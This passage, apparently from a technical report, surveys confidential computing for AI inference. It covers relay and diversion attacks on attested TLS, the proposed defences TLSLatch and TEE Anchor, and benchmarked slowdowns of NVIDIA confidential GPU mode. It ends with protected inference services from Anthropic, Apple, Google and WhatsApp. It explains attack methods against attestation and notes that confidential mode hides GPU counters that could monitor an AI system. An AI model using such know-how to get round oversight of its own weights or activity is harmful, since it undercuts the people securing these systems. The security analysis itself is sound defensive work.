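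Two security advisories from August 2026 show how such checks fail in practice. Edgeless Systems makes Contrast, which runs packaged programs called container images inside confidential virtual machines. The company disclosed that the policies Contrast generated did not detect every substitution of an image. Cocos AI, a system for confidential AI workloads, could accept reports from AMD machines even when the report data field was empty. Such a report is not linked to the verifier's request, even if its signature is valid. Sardar and colleagues list both flaws as critical, with scores of at least 9 on the industry's 10-point severity scale.

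### Where the connection ends

A user's app reaches the inference server through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. In the opening handshake, the app picks a secret number x and sends X = g^x, and the server picks a secret number y and sends Y = g^y. Each side can compute g^xy from its own secret and the other side's public value, but an eavesdropper who sees only X and Y cannot feasibly do so. Both sides derive encryption keys from g^xy and a running hash of the handshake messages. The server also signs the handshake with a longer-lasting key, which a certificate ties to a domain name.

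TLS identifies a server by name, while attestation identifies the software it runs. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that both checks can pass while the client's data goes to the wrong place, because the name may belong to one machine and the attestation report to another.

Intel's RA-TLS protocol links the attestation report to the TLS connection by putting a hash of the server's TLS key in the report data. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which describes the protocol, cites earlier researchers who considered this link crucial.

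In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found that RA-TLS and a design proposed at the IETF both allowed diversion attacks. Both protocols send a report in place of the usual certificate, so the client learns which software the server runs but not which server it has reached. Usama and Peg (2026) add that the measurement does not include the server's network name. An attacker who controls the network can therefore redirect the connection to any TEE that runs the same software.

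If that other machine is sound, the prompt still reaches approved software, but the client cannot tell whether the attacker has already compromised the machine. Sardar and colleagues warn that one compromised TEE anywhere could undermine all attested TLS connections.

In a relay attack, the user's connection ends at the attacker's machine, while the report comes from a genuine machine elsewhere. The attacker can forward each request to the genuine service and return its answer, so the user notices nothing. A nonce doesn't help, because the attacker can forward that too.

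### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied designs that send the report during the handshake. They tested seven such designs, each with a different value that a server could put in the report data to prevent relays. They modeled each design in ProVerif, a program that assumes the underlying cryptography is sound and searches for ways an attacker could misuse the messages. All seven designs allowed relay attacks.

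| Value in the report data | Weakness | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Attacker can forward it | Meta's earlier specification |
| Separate attestation nonce | Attacker can forward it | None named |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's opening message | Contains no secret shared by the two ends | None named |
| Server's public key | Fails if the private key leaks | None named |
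| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Contains no secret shared by the two ends | None named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Fails if the private key leaks | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | Fails if the private key leaks | An IETF draft |

Some of these attacks are much harder than others. If the report contains only a nonce, the attacker needs only a genuine machine that will respond. If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which should have stayed inside the guest.

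The researchers' security goal is that a client and a server hold the same secret whenever the client accepts evidence the server produced. They apply this goal to three secrets: first g^xy, then the key that encrypts the rest of the handshake, then the key that encrypts application data. Only the last protects a user's prompt or the company's decryption key.

A report sent during the handshake cannot directly cover that last key. Both sides derive that key from a hash of all the messages up to the server's final handshake message, and one of those messages contains the report. To cover the key, the server would have to put into the report a hash that depends on the finished report.

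Sardar and his co-authors therefore recommend attesting after the handshake, when the two ends already share a secret that the report can cover. The server can also repeat the attestation during a long connection. Sardar co-authored an IETF draft for this approach, so he is not neutral about the alternatives. Some developers have nonetheless acted on the findings. An affected IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026, and the software company Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September. The IETF now has a working group on attested TLS, called SEAT, which Sardar (2026) describes as the organization's first to have formal analysis in its charter.

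### How serious the relay flaw is

CVE-2026-33697 is the relay flaw's entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 and says it affects only versions 0.4.0 through 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. The attacker must first extract the temporary private key that the guest uses for TLS. Because the attestation evidence covers that key but not the connection, the attacker can then relay the session. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* links the same entry to Meta and Edgeless Systems. Edgeless has published a separate advisory for Contrast, and in September 2026 Sardar and colleagues still considered both Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

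Researchers disagree about how much it matters that an attacker needs a stolen key. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that stealing the key from an up-to-date machine takes a physical attack, leaving aside bugs in the guest's own software, which he considers outside the TEE's job. Sardar and colleagues argue that the key could also be exposed if an administrator supplies it from outside while the guest is running, or if the guest generates a predictable one. For the second case, they cite a 2025 flaw in which some AMD Zen 5 processors returned poor random numbers while signaling success. The hardware signs whatever public key the guest supplies, so a valid report cannot show how the guest generated the private key or who else has it.

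Sardar's position is more useful to a company deciding whether to deploy such a system, because bugs in large inference servers are common and attestation was meant to reduce what an attacker gains from a stolen TLS key.

Sardar and colleagues also compare severity scores, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing because none of the hardware flaws they list scored above 5.9. That comparison is weak evidence because two of the physical attacks on their list have no score, even though they can defeat the hardware's protection entirely.

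### TLSLatch

Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch to prevent relays without changing applications or TLS software. They identify two ways a relay can succeed. An attacker who has the service's certificate key and access to a TEE that the client would accept can use that TEE directly. An attacker without such a TEE can copy the secret that the attested connection depends on and use it on an ordinary machine. Copying is easiest when the certificate and the attestation use the same private key, because stealing it defeats both checks.

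TLSLatch separates them. The server keeps its ordinary certificate, and the report covers Y, the value the server generated for this one connection. The report data contains

b = H(role, group, Y)

Here *role* marks the sender as the server, and *group* identifies the mathematical setting for the key exchange. The client computes b from the Y it received and compares it with the value in the report. If an attacker substitutes its own Y, the genuine guest will not produce a report for it. If the attacker forwards the genuine Y, the report matches, but the attacker does not know y and so cannot read the traffic.

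The client must also avoid sending anything sensitive before the attestation report passes. A small program on the client's machine lets the opening message through, holds everything after it until the report passes, and then stops intervening in the connection.

The digest b contains only public data, but Sardar and colleagues argue that a binding needs a secret shared by both ends. Gu and colleagues explicitly assume in their proof that y stays inside the guest. They also assume that nobody can forge a report, that the client releases nothing until both checks pass, and that TLS is secure. Under these assumptions, an attacker who holds only the certificate key can recover a random request of ℓ bits with probability at most 2^−ℓ plus a negligible amount, which is essentially no better than guessing.

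The proof covers only full handshakes, so clients must disable the TLS shortcuts that resume an earlier session or send data before the handshake finishes. It also assumes that the attacker does not control an accepted TEE.

Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch on confidential virtual machines from Hygon, a Chinese processor maker. It added 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds to a 1-kilobyte request, depending on the client's operating system. For 64-megabyte transfers, the total time rose by 0.4% to 4.6%, because almost all of the added delay occurs during connection setup.

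Hardware report generation limits how many new connections a busy service can handle. Each report took 3.37 milliseconds, which allows about 297 a second, and TLSLatch handled 271 new connections a second with 64 running at once. A batch version that covers many connections with one report handled 2,894 a second, or 94% of the rate for unprotected TLS. But its confirmations arrived several seconds after the requests, so a user would learn of a relay only after the attacker had the prompt.

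### TEE Anchor

In 2025, researchers extracted secrets from TEEs by fitting a device between the processor and its memory. Such attacks need physical access, so Sakurai responded by letting a verifier check who manages a machine.

Every major TEE design gives each processor a unique identifier, which Sakurai calls the Chip ID. With TEE Anchor, an organization records the Chip IDs of its machines and signs a certificate for each. The verifier performs ordinary attestation, then compares the Chip ID in the evidence with the one in the organization's certificate. A report from any other machine fails the comparison, even if the attacker has stolen that machine's signing key, because the processor maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's Chip ID.

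Sakurai argues that this also protects against diversion and relay attacks. A diverted connection could reach only another of the organization's machines, where the attacker has no physical access. A relay would need a stolen private key, which under his assumptions also requires physical access. His argument about relays fails if a software bug leaks the key.

The prototype added about 5.2 milliseconds (36%) to the verification of an Intel TDX report. On SGX, where a remote Microsoft service did the ordinary verification, it added 5.5 milliseconds (4.5%). Sakurai tested the Arm version with an emulator because no production hardware was available.

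TEE Anchor assumes that the organization guards its machines, buys them from honest suppliers and revokes a machine's certificate when it sells the machine. These assumptions suit a user who trusts a cloud provider but worries that somebody will pass off a compromised machine as the provider's. TEE Anchor does little for a customer who regards the provider as the adversary, because the provider controls the building and the certificates. The certificate shows who claims to manage the machine but doesn't show where the machine is.

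Clients also need a trustworthy way to obtain the certificates. Sardar and colleagues report that participants in the IETF's working group have asked how a client can learn which Chip IDs are legitimate. Sakurai's design does not cover how to distribute certificates efficiently.

As an alternative, AMD can issue a signing key that ties a report to a particular cloud provider, and Intel has proposed certificates of ownership for its platforms. The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to establishing location. Its members keep a shared registry that links Chip IDs to physical sites, and they approve additions by majority vote, sometimes after visiting a site in person. This takes more work than issuing a certificate, but it does not leave the decision to the machine's operator alone.

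### Whoever holds the maker's keys

A verifier accepts a signing key because the chip maker certified it. According to Sakurai, the maker also knows either the signing key or the secret from which the chip derives it. Whoever controls the maker's root key could certify a signing key that isn't in any chip, then use it to sign a report containing any hash and any firmware version. The report would pass every check in the procedure. The person controlling the root key might be a thief, an employee, or an official of a government with legal power over the company.

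Sardar (2026) raises this as a problem for European governments that depend on chip makers outside Europe and also warns of supply-chain attacks. The same concern would arise in an AI treaty if one party's companies made the chips that the other party relied on for verification.

TEE Anchor adds a root of trust but does not protect against a dishonest maker, because the organization's certificate covers only the Chip ID. The maker could certify a false signing key under the Chip ID of an endorsed machine, and both checks would pass. The organization could prevent this by certifying the signing key as well. Sakurai decided against this because signing keys change with each firmware update, and the organization would have to reissue its certificates each time.

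Outsiders cannot easily audit TEE hardware, which Gloria Z considers the biggest problem with using TEEs in AI governance. Open chip designs would address part of this problem by letting outsiders look for mistakes and back doors. However, a published design does not prove that a factory followed it or change who holds the root key.

Several independent roots of trust would help more with checking results than with keeping data secret. A verifier could run the same computation on an AMD machine and an Intel machine and compare the results, so that one dishonest maker could not falsify the answer unnoticed. Secrecy would get worse, because the weights and prompts would be on both machines and either maker could expose them. Splitting the decryption key between the two machines would keep it from either maker only until one machine reassembled it to decrypt the weights. From then on, the secrecy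 of the weights would depend on that machine's maker alone.

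## Protected memory on AI accelerators and its measured cost

Large language models usually run on accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). While a model answers a prompt, the GPU's own memory holds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX do not protect that memory. A host that could not read the weights inside a confidential guest could read them once the guest copied them to an ordinary GPU.

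*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), an early proposal, redesigned the part of the GPU that receives commands so that the host's software could not reach a protected program's GPU memory. The paper emulated the new hardware on existing NVIDIA GPUs and reported overheads of 17% to 33%, mostly from encrypting traffic to and from the GPU. Ascend-CC (2024) and GuardAIn (2025) are research designs for neural processing units, another kind of AI accelerator. Ascend-CC does not need a TEE on the host's processor.

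NVIDIA brought protected GPU memory to market with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the result as a single protected domain that spans the CPU and the GPU.

### A prompt's route to the GPU and back

Before the company's guest sends any data to a GPU, it has to confirm that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, each GPU has a private key that is fused into the chip at the factory and that software cannot read. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the GPU creates an attestation key at startup and certifies it with this private key. The GPU then signs a report, which the verifier checks using NVIDIA's certificates and reference values, much as it would check a processor's report.

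NVIDIA becomes another root of trust alongside Intel or AMD. A key server can require attestation reports from both the processor and the GPU before it releases the key that decrypts the model's weights, but researchers with physical access to a server have since bypassed the GPU check. Schambach and colleagues found that the two attestations together took 1.16 seconds on average, and they normally run only once, at startup.

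The guest's driver and the GPU's firmware also agree on session keys, using the same kind of key exchange as TLS. A prompt then takes this route:

1. The guest decrypts the user's prompt into its private memory, which the GPU cannot read.
2. The driver encrypts the data for the GPU and puts it in a bounce buffer, a staging area in shared memory. The host can read the buffer but finds only ciphertext.
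3. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the link between processor and GPU. It checks the data for tampering and decrypts it into the protected region of its own memory.
4. The guest sends commands for the calculations, also over a protected channel.
5. The GPU computes the next token (a word or part of one) and returns it through a bounce buffer. The guest and GPU repeat the last two steps until the answer is complete.

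The link is better protected than the processor's memory in one respect. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that every message uses a new counter value, so identical messages produce different ciphertexts. Each end keeps its own count, so the receiver can detect a replayed message.

A guest needs bounce buffers because a device can't normally read its private memory. A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), lets a guest check a device, such as a GPU, and then allow it to access private memory directly, while hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe link. Intel's version is TDX Connect. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can work this way with a compatible processor, firmware and driver. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid reported in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance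 on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that this support was still not shipping for their server.

Direct access also requires more trust in the GPU, because a malicious GPU could misuse any private memory the guest had opened to it. Bounce buffers limit the GPU to the guest's shared pages.

### An administrator inside the guest

Protecting the guest from the host's software does not help if the host's administrator can log in to the guest. Many clouds manage programs with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential guest and act there with full rights.

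EnclaveX attests the application as well as the guest and GPU. A module in the guest's kernel hashes the running program, and a separate service releases the decryption keys only to a program with an approved hash. EnclaveX also disables the kernel's memory-dumping features. It added about 15 milliseconds to attestation and no measurable delay to inference, partly because it does not add another layer of memory encryption. It therefore relies entirely on the guest's kernel to keep the administrator out of the program's memory.

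### GPU memory is fenced off, probably not encrypted

Sources disagree about whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says it does not, citing an outside analysis of NVIDIA's architecture that describes a firewall blocking access to the protected region. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) also omits GPU memory from its list of what NVIDIA encrypts. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they did not test this.

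The firewall account is better supported, although speed tests alone are not conclusive. Yin and Wang tested a B300, a Blackwell GPU, in confidential mode and found that matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, while a test that mainly read and wrote GPU memory ran at 91.2%.

A firewall blocks software from reading the memory, but the data is unencrypted, so someone who tapped the memory's wiring could read it. Tapping the wiring is difficult on data-center GPUs because the memory is in the same package as the GPU chip. The RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card that also has a confidential mode, uses GDDR7 memory chips mounted on the circuit board, so its packaging does not provide the same protection.

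NVIDIA does not promise protection against "sophisticated physical attacks" or denial of service. Its goals do include protection against devices attached to the PCIe link or the CPU's memory. A GPU cannot protect the CPU's memory by itself, because the CPU encrypts that memory, and both AMD and Intel exclude some attacks on the memory bus from their own promises.

### Several GPUs in one guest

When a model is too large for one GPU, developers split it across several, which exchange partial results over a fast link called NVLink. On Hopper, the multi-GPU mode gives one guest all eight GPUs in a server, and the traffic between those GPUs is unencrypted. According to NVIDIA, the attestation evidence in this mode also covers the four switches that connect the GPUs.

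Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, so the guest no longer has to trust the switches with plaintext. Several guests can share a server, with one, two, four or eight GPUs each. The host still runs the software that configures the switches, and Yin and Wang found that a guest's attestation evidence covers neither that software nor the routes it sets up. The host could presumably use the software to disrupt the traffic, though the encryption should keep the contents secret.

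The next generation extends protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links among them. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus. NVIDIA also says the system protects GPU memory, which could mean encryption or a firewall.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Researchers measure the overhead of confidential mode by running the same model with protection on and off. The comparison does not test the strength of the protection, which Asad and Grunseid explicitly take as given. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, turned off Secure Boot, which restricts a machine to signed boot software. Schambach and colleagues used a pre-production processor and had to skip a signature check on its attestation report.

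The table gives the share of throughput (tokens per second) that each system lost. All the tests used Intel TDX, so the results may not apply to AMD.

| Benchmark | GPUs | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, batches of 1 to 64 | about 26% to 39% |
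| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software, 1 to 32 requests at once | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software, 32 requests at once | about 3% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Kimi K2.6, standard software, 1 to 32 requests at once | 48% to 30% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, adapted software, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% |

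Some figures in the table differ from the published ones because researchers calculate percentages differently. Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, which they calculate as a share of the slower, protected result. The table gives the losses as a share of the unprotected result. Schambach and colleagues report overheads of 35.0% to 62.8%. If throughput had fallen by 62.8%, each token would have taken about 2.7 times as long, but the delay between tokens rose by at most 73.9%. They probably divided by the slower result too, and the table converts their figures on that assumption.

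NVIDIA's headline claims 98% of normal performance. Only two of its 14 throughput results show a loss of 2% or less.

Several of the researchers work for companies with a commercial interest in the technology. Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, runs its models in TEEs, but they reported some of the highest overheads.

### What users would notice

Users notice how long the first token takes and how quickly the rest follow. In Asad and Grunseid's test of Qwen3-8B with 64 simultaneous requests, confidential mode raised the wait for the first token from 259 to 409 milliseconds and the time per token after that from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. Schambach and colleagues found that the first token took 38.3% longer in confidential mode with a 32-token prompt, but only 11.2% longer with 1,024 tokens.

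Wang and colleagues report that, with protection on, the first token took 21.8% longer for Mistral and 27.8% longer for Qwen. Mistral's wait rose from 280 to 341 seconds, and waits that long suggest a badly overloaded server. The test sent ten requests a second, while the same kind of machine completed at most about 1.5 a second in a separate test. Most of the wait was therefore probably time in a queue, which grows when the server gets even slightly slower. Once Mistral started answering, it took about 35 seconds to finish without protection and 40 seconds with it.

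The separate test is more useful for planning capacity. In confidential mode, Qwen's throughput reached its limit of 0.84 requests a second with 32 requests in progress. Without protection, throughput kept rising until 40 requests were in progress, when it reached 1.01 requests a second.

### Why the cost varies

The GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed in confidential mode. Most of the cost comes from communication with the processor, and much of that is a fixed delay for each command. For one step of generation, in which the model produces a token for every request in the batch, the added time as a share of the original time is roughly

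n × c / t

Here n is the number of commands per step, c is the extra delay per command, and t is the duration of the step without protection.

Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12.25 microseconds. They ran Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM, a popular program for serving models, which sent about 185 commands per step. At 12.25 microseconds per command, protection would add 2.27 milliseconds to each step. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Each step took 50% longer, so throughput fell by a third.

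A larger batch gives the GPU more work per step without adding many commands. If the same step took 20 milliseconds, the extra 2.28 milliseconds would add only 11%. Longer prompts help for the same reason. Verma and Drean ran Gemma 4 31B on one B300 and found that the throughput loss fell from 22% with short prompts and answers to 11% with long ones.

Software can also reduce n. A CUDA graph records a sequence of GPU commands so that the processor can start them all with a single command. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long when the processor sent every command separately, but only 1.04 times as long with a graph.

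Copying each token from the GPU back to the CPU adds another delay. Serving software normally prepares the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode the copy can block the software until it finishes, leaving the GPU idle. NVIDIA's adapted software moves the copy to a separate thread so the main program can continue.

Asad and Grunseid credit such changes with cutting the single-GPU performance loss from 34–39% to under 1%. Their comparison somewhat overstates the improvement because the second test used a model nine times larger. But they also report that the changes cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed.

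### Model size

Protected memory usually slows bigger models by a smaller percentage, because the GPU does more arithmetic for each command. On a single H200, Verma and Drean found a throughput loss of 8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

On the H100, the larger Qwen model lost more than Mistral, which seems to contradict this. The reason is probably that Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. It uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, fewer than Mistral's 7 billion. Yin and Wang found a similar pattern on the B300, where a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma lost 27.6% and a standard version of similar total size lost 14.2%. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause of their H100 result, so this explanation has not been proven.

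This also helps explain EnclaveX's high figures. Schambach and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights and limited prompts and answers to 128 tokens, all of which leave the GPU with little work per command. They also used an older version of NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM serving software, while Verma and Drean tested a later version that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode.

### Moving large amounts of data

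Link speed hardly affects sending a prompt, which is only a few kilobytes, but it matters more when loading a model. Yin and Wang found that confidential mode cut the processor-to-GPU transfer rate on the B300 from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes a second. The model GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load with its standard loader and 8.4 seconds with a loader that opened several protected channels at once.

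Servers also move data when they save a conversation's intermediate results in the processor's memory and restore them later. In one test, restoring them in confidential mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. A company that often swaps models or resumes old conversations should therefore expect a larger slowdown than most of the benchmarks show.

### Newer and more numerous GPUs

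The percentage slowdown can be larger on a faster GPU, because the running time t shrinks while the delay per command does not. Verma and Drean also found that the delay itself grew from Hopper to Blackwell. Confidential mode made a command take about twice as long on Hopper and 3.5 times as long on Blackwell.

Splitting a model across GPUs adds more delays. Asad and Grunseid found that a small write from one Blackwell GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7, and they attributed this to NVLink encryption. Verma and Drean measured an extra 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Hopper does not encrypt NVLink, so their results suggest another cause. They suspect that the GPU's firmware does extra setup work for each exchange.

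Encryption itself reduces bandwidth between GPUs, by 10% to 18% in Asad and Grunseid's measurements. Blackwell's switches also cannot add up partial results for the GPUs, because the data passing through them is encrypted. Using fewer GPUs can reduce the overhead. MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, and four GPUs still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight.

In benchmarks on eight Blackwell GPUs, Kimi lost 30% to 48% and MiniMax lost about 3%. Software probably explains much of the gap, since Kimi ran on standard vLLM and MiniMax ran on a version of SGLang, another serving program, modified by NVIDIA. The loss also depends on answer length. MiniMax lost 14.4% when its answers were 256 tokens long, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while reading a prompt, and reading the prompt takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

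### Monitoring costs more

Confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, because an outsider could use them to infer what a guest is doing. This also removes information that a host could use to monitor an AI system.

A monitor inside the guest can still read the model's activations, but doing so adds overhead. Verma and Drean report that one interpretability tool could not use CUDA graphs. In their tests of vLLM, turning the graphs off added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead of confidential mode.

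## Inference services built to keep prompts and weights from the host

A company that runs a service on a protected processor and GPU also has to write the software that runs in the guest, deliver encrypted weights to it, and give users a way to send prompts that only the guest can decrypt. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, is a reference design for a complete service.

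### Secret prompts and secret weights

The design involves three parties: the model's owner, the users, and the service provider that owns the machines. Each assumes the other two might try to steal from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the secrecy of users' data and of the model as separate aims, and a service can pursue one without the other.

If a provider decrypts each prompt at its own front end before passing it to the guest, the weights stay secret but the provider sees every prompt. To prevent this, the user's device has to check the guest's attestation report and encrypt the prompt so that only the guest can decrypt it. The user must still trust the model's owner unless somebody can inspect the guest's software, an inspection that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list as optional.

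Keeping the weights secret lets an owner run its model on a cloud provider's or a customer's machines. The owner of a dangerous model may also want to keep the weights from its own staff. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels, the top two for models that state-backed attackers would try to steal. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the top two levels call for audited code, an encryption key that never leaves the TEE, and protection against physical attacks. Current hardware does not meet the last requirement, since Intel and AMD exclude many physical attacks on a running machine from their threat models.

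### The loader

The program inside the guest is a general-purpose loader that can run many different models. In the rented-machine example, it would work like this:

1. The host starts the guest and gives it one fixed channel to the outside.
2. The guest copies the encrypted weights from cloud storage.
3. The guest sends its attestation report to the key server and receives the decryption key.
4. The guest decrypts the weights and loads the model onto the accelerator.
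5. A user's device checks the guest's report and sends an encrypted prompt. The guest decrypts it, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

The host can read the loader's code before starting the guest, so the developer has to keep passwords, keys and details of the model's architecture out of it. Leaving out the architecture details also makes auditing easier, because the loader can then work with many models and rarely needs to change.

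A user can tell which model answered only if the loader also measures the model's files, because the loader's own hash does not identify the model.

### Where to keep the key

The developer encrypts the finished weights and can then store them on ordinary cloud disks. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one message, so an 810-gigabyte model must be split into at least 12 messages.

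Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the service that holds the decryption key:

- The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, and some of these services can check attestation reports. But anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the access policy, grant themselves permission and decrypt the stored weights without attacking the TEE at all.
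- A key server on the developer's own machine prevents such policy edits in the cloud account. The developer then has to secure the server and its connection, and has to write code that checks attestation reports correctly.
- A key service inside the TEE keeps the key away from everybody's administrators, as RAND's top levels require. It is hard to build on TEEs that have no permanent storage, because a restart can erase the key.

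They also suggest logging every use of the key and keeping the key service offline except when a guest needs to load the weights. None of this protects copies of the weights left over from training, so the developer has to destroy those copies or train the model inside a TEE too.

### From source code to hash

Whoever builds the guest's software can add something not in the reviewed source. A reproducible build guards against this because the same source and tools always produce an identical file. The model's owner can publish the file, and the provider can build its own copy and compare the two.

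Every step has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, packing it into a container and converting the container into a TEE image. A timestamp added at any step would change the hash. If a reproducible build isn't practical, an analyst can compare the finished program with its source, or the parties can rely on an image that an outside group has built and vouched for. Both alternatives are weaker, because an analyst can miss a well-hidden change and an outside group can make mistakes.

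Reproducible builds do not protect against compromised build tools, because two parties who use the same compromised compiler will get the same compromised program, with matching hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk whose speakers showed that developers were downloading build tools for SGX enclaves over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced the tools.

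### Native and bridged accelerators

An accelerator with native support has its own TEE. In the simplest version, only the accelerator can decrypt the prompts and weights, so the software on the processor just forwards ciphertext and needs no protection. NVIDIA's GPUs usually rely on a second TEE on the processor.

The alternative is to attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's TEE. Either hardware rules can allow only the guest to reach the accelerator, or the TEE can be defined to include the whole virtual machine and its accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this bridged approach is not completely secure, because data travels unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator. The accelerator still needs isolated memory and a way to turn off its debugging features.

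### Risks that the design leaves

Some of the risks that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list come with the components a company buys. The processor, hypervisor or accelerator may have flaws, including side channels. A supplier may ship a component with a back door. An attacker may break the encryption or steal the key that signs attestation reports.

The company can introduce the others itself:

- A guest that can start in debugging mode lets an attacker watch it run.
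- A bug in the code that reads prompts or network replies can give an attacker control of the guest.
- A careless access policy can release the key to something other than the approved guest.
- An attacker can start a retired version of the guest with a known flaw, if the key server still accepts it.
- A thief can keep the encrypted weights until someone finds a way to decrypt them.
- Malware on a developer's computer or the build machine can alter the guest before anyone measures it.

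The list does not rank these risks because it has no incident counts or probabilities. But a company directly controls the second group, and many of those failures can happen without a flaw in the TEE.

### Apple, Google and WhatsApp

Apple, Google and Meta have built services that process phone users' requests on protected servers. All three companies mainly promise to keep prompts secret. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced the first service in 2024, on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* extended it in June 2026 to Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that combines AMD processors with TPUs, Google's own accelerators. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025; now in its third version, October 2026) describes one that uses AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100s.

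| | Apple | Google | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the servers attest | Software on each server; on Google Cloud, the host's software and firmware too | Front-end servers to the user's device, and the other servers to one another | Guest's boot software and later files, including models and system prompts; the guest checks the GPU |
| Who can check | Security researchers, using Apple's tools | Auditors; wider inspection of attestation evidence is planned | Eligible researchers; users can export a report |
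| Protection against singling out a user | Outside relay and one-time tokens | Outside relay and anonymous tokens | Outside relay, anonymous credentials and rules for choosing servers |
| What operators can see | Restricted metrics and error logs | Anonymous statistics and whatever the export rules allow | Approved log lines, counters, processor and GPU load, web searches |
| Public code | Program files, and source for some components | Hashes of the server programs, and some open-source components | Program files for eligible researchers; models and system prompts stay private |

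WhatsApp and Google differ in who checks a server. WhatsApp's app carries a copy of AMD's root key and checks the server's signed report. Google's client instead accepts a server that proves it holds a key Google issues to machines that pass its internal check. This helps protect against an intruder in Google's network, but it is weaker evidence for a user who doubts Google, because Google makes the accelerator, sets the expected values and issues the key. The security firm NCC Group reviewed parts of Google's system, including its relay and transparency log (NCC Group, 2025), and also reviewed WhatsApp's service (NCC Group, 2025).

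Apple's requirements for Google Cloud are the strictest. Any component that could leak user data must have its attestation backed by roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. Apple also says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop a privileged attacker. It includes the host's software in the trusted computing base and bans privileged access there too. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed this host software as open source.

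### Public logs of approved software

A reproducible build shows that a program matches its source, but an operator could still run a different program for one user. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. The operator records the hash of every approved program in an append-only log, and the user's device refuses any server running a program whose hash is not in the log. The operator can still log a malicious program, but doing so leaves a record for others to find.

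Many such logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries, pair by pair, into a single root hash. In a log with a million entries, a device can confirm that one entry is present by checking about 20 hashes. An auditor can also confirm that a new root includes every entry covered by an old one.

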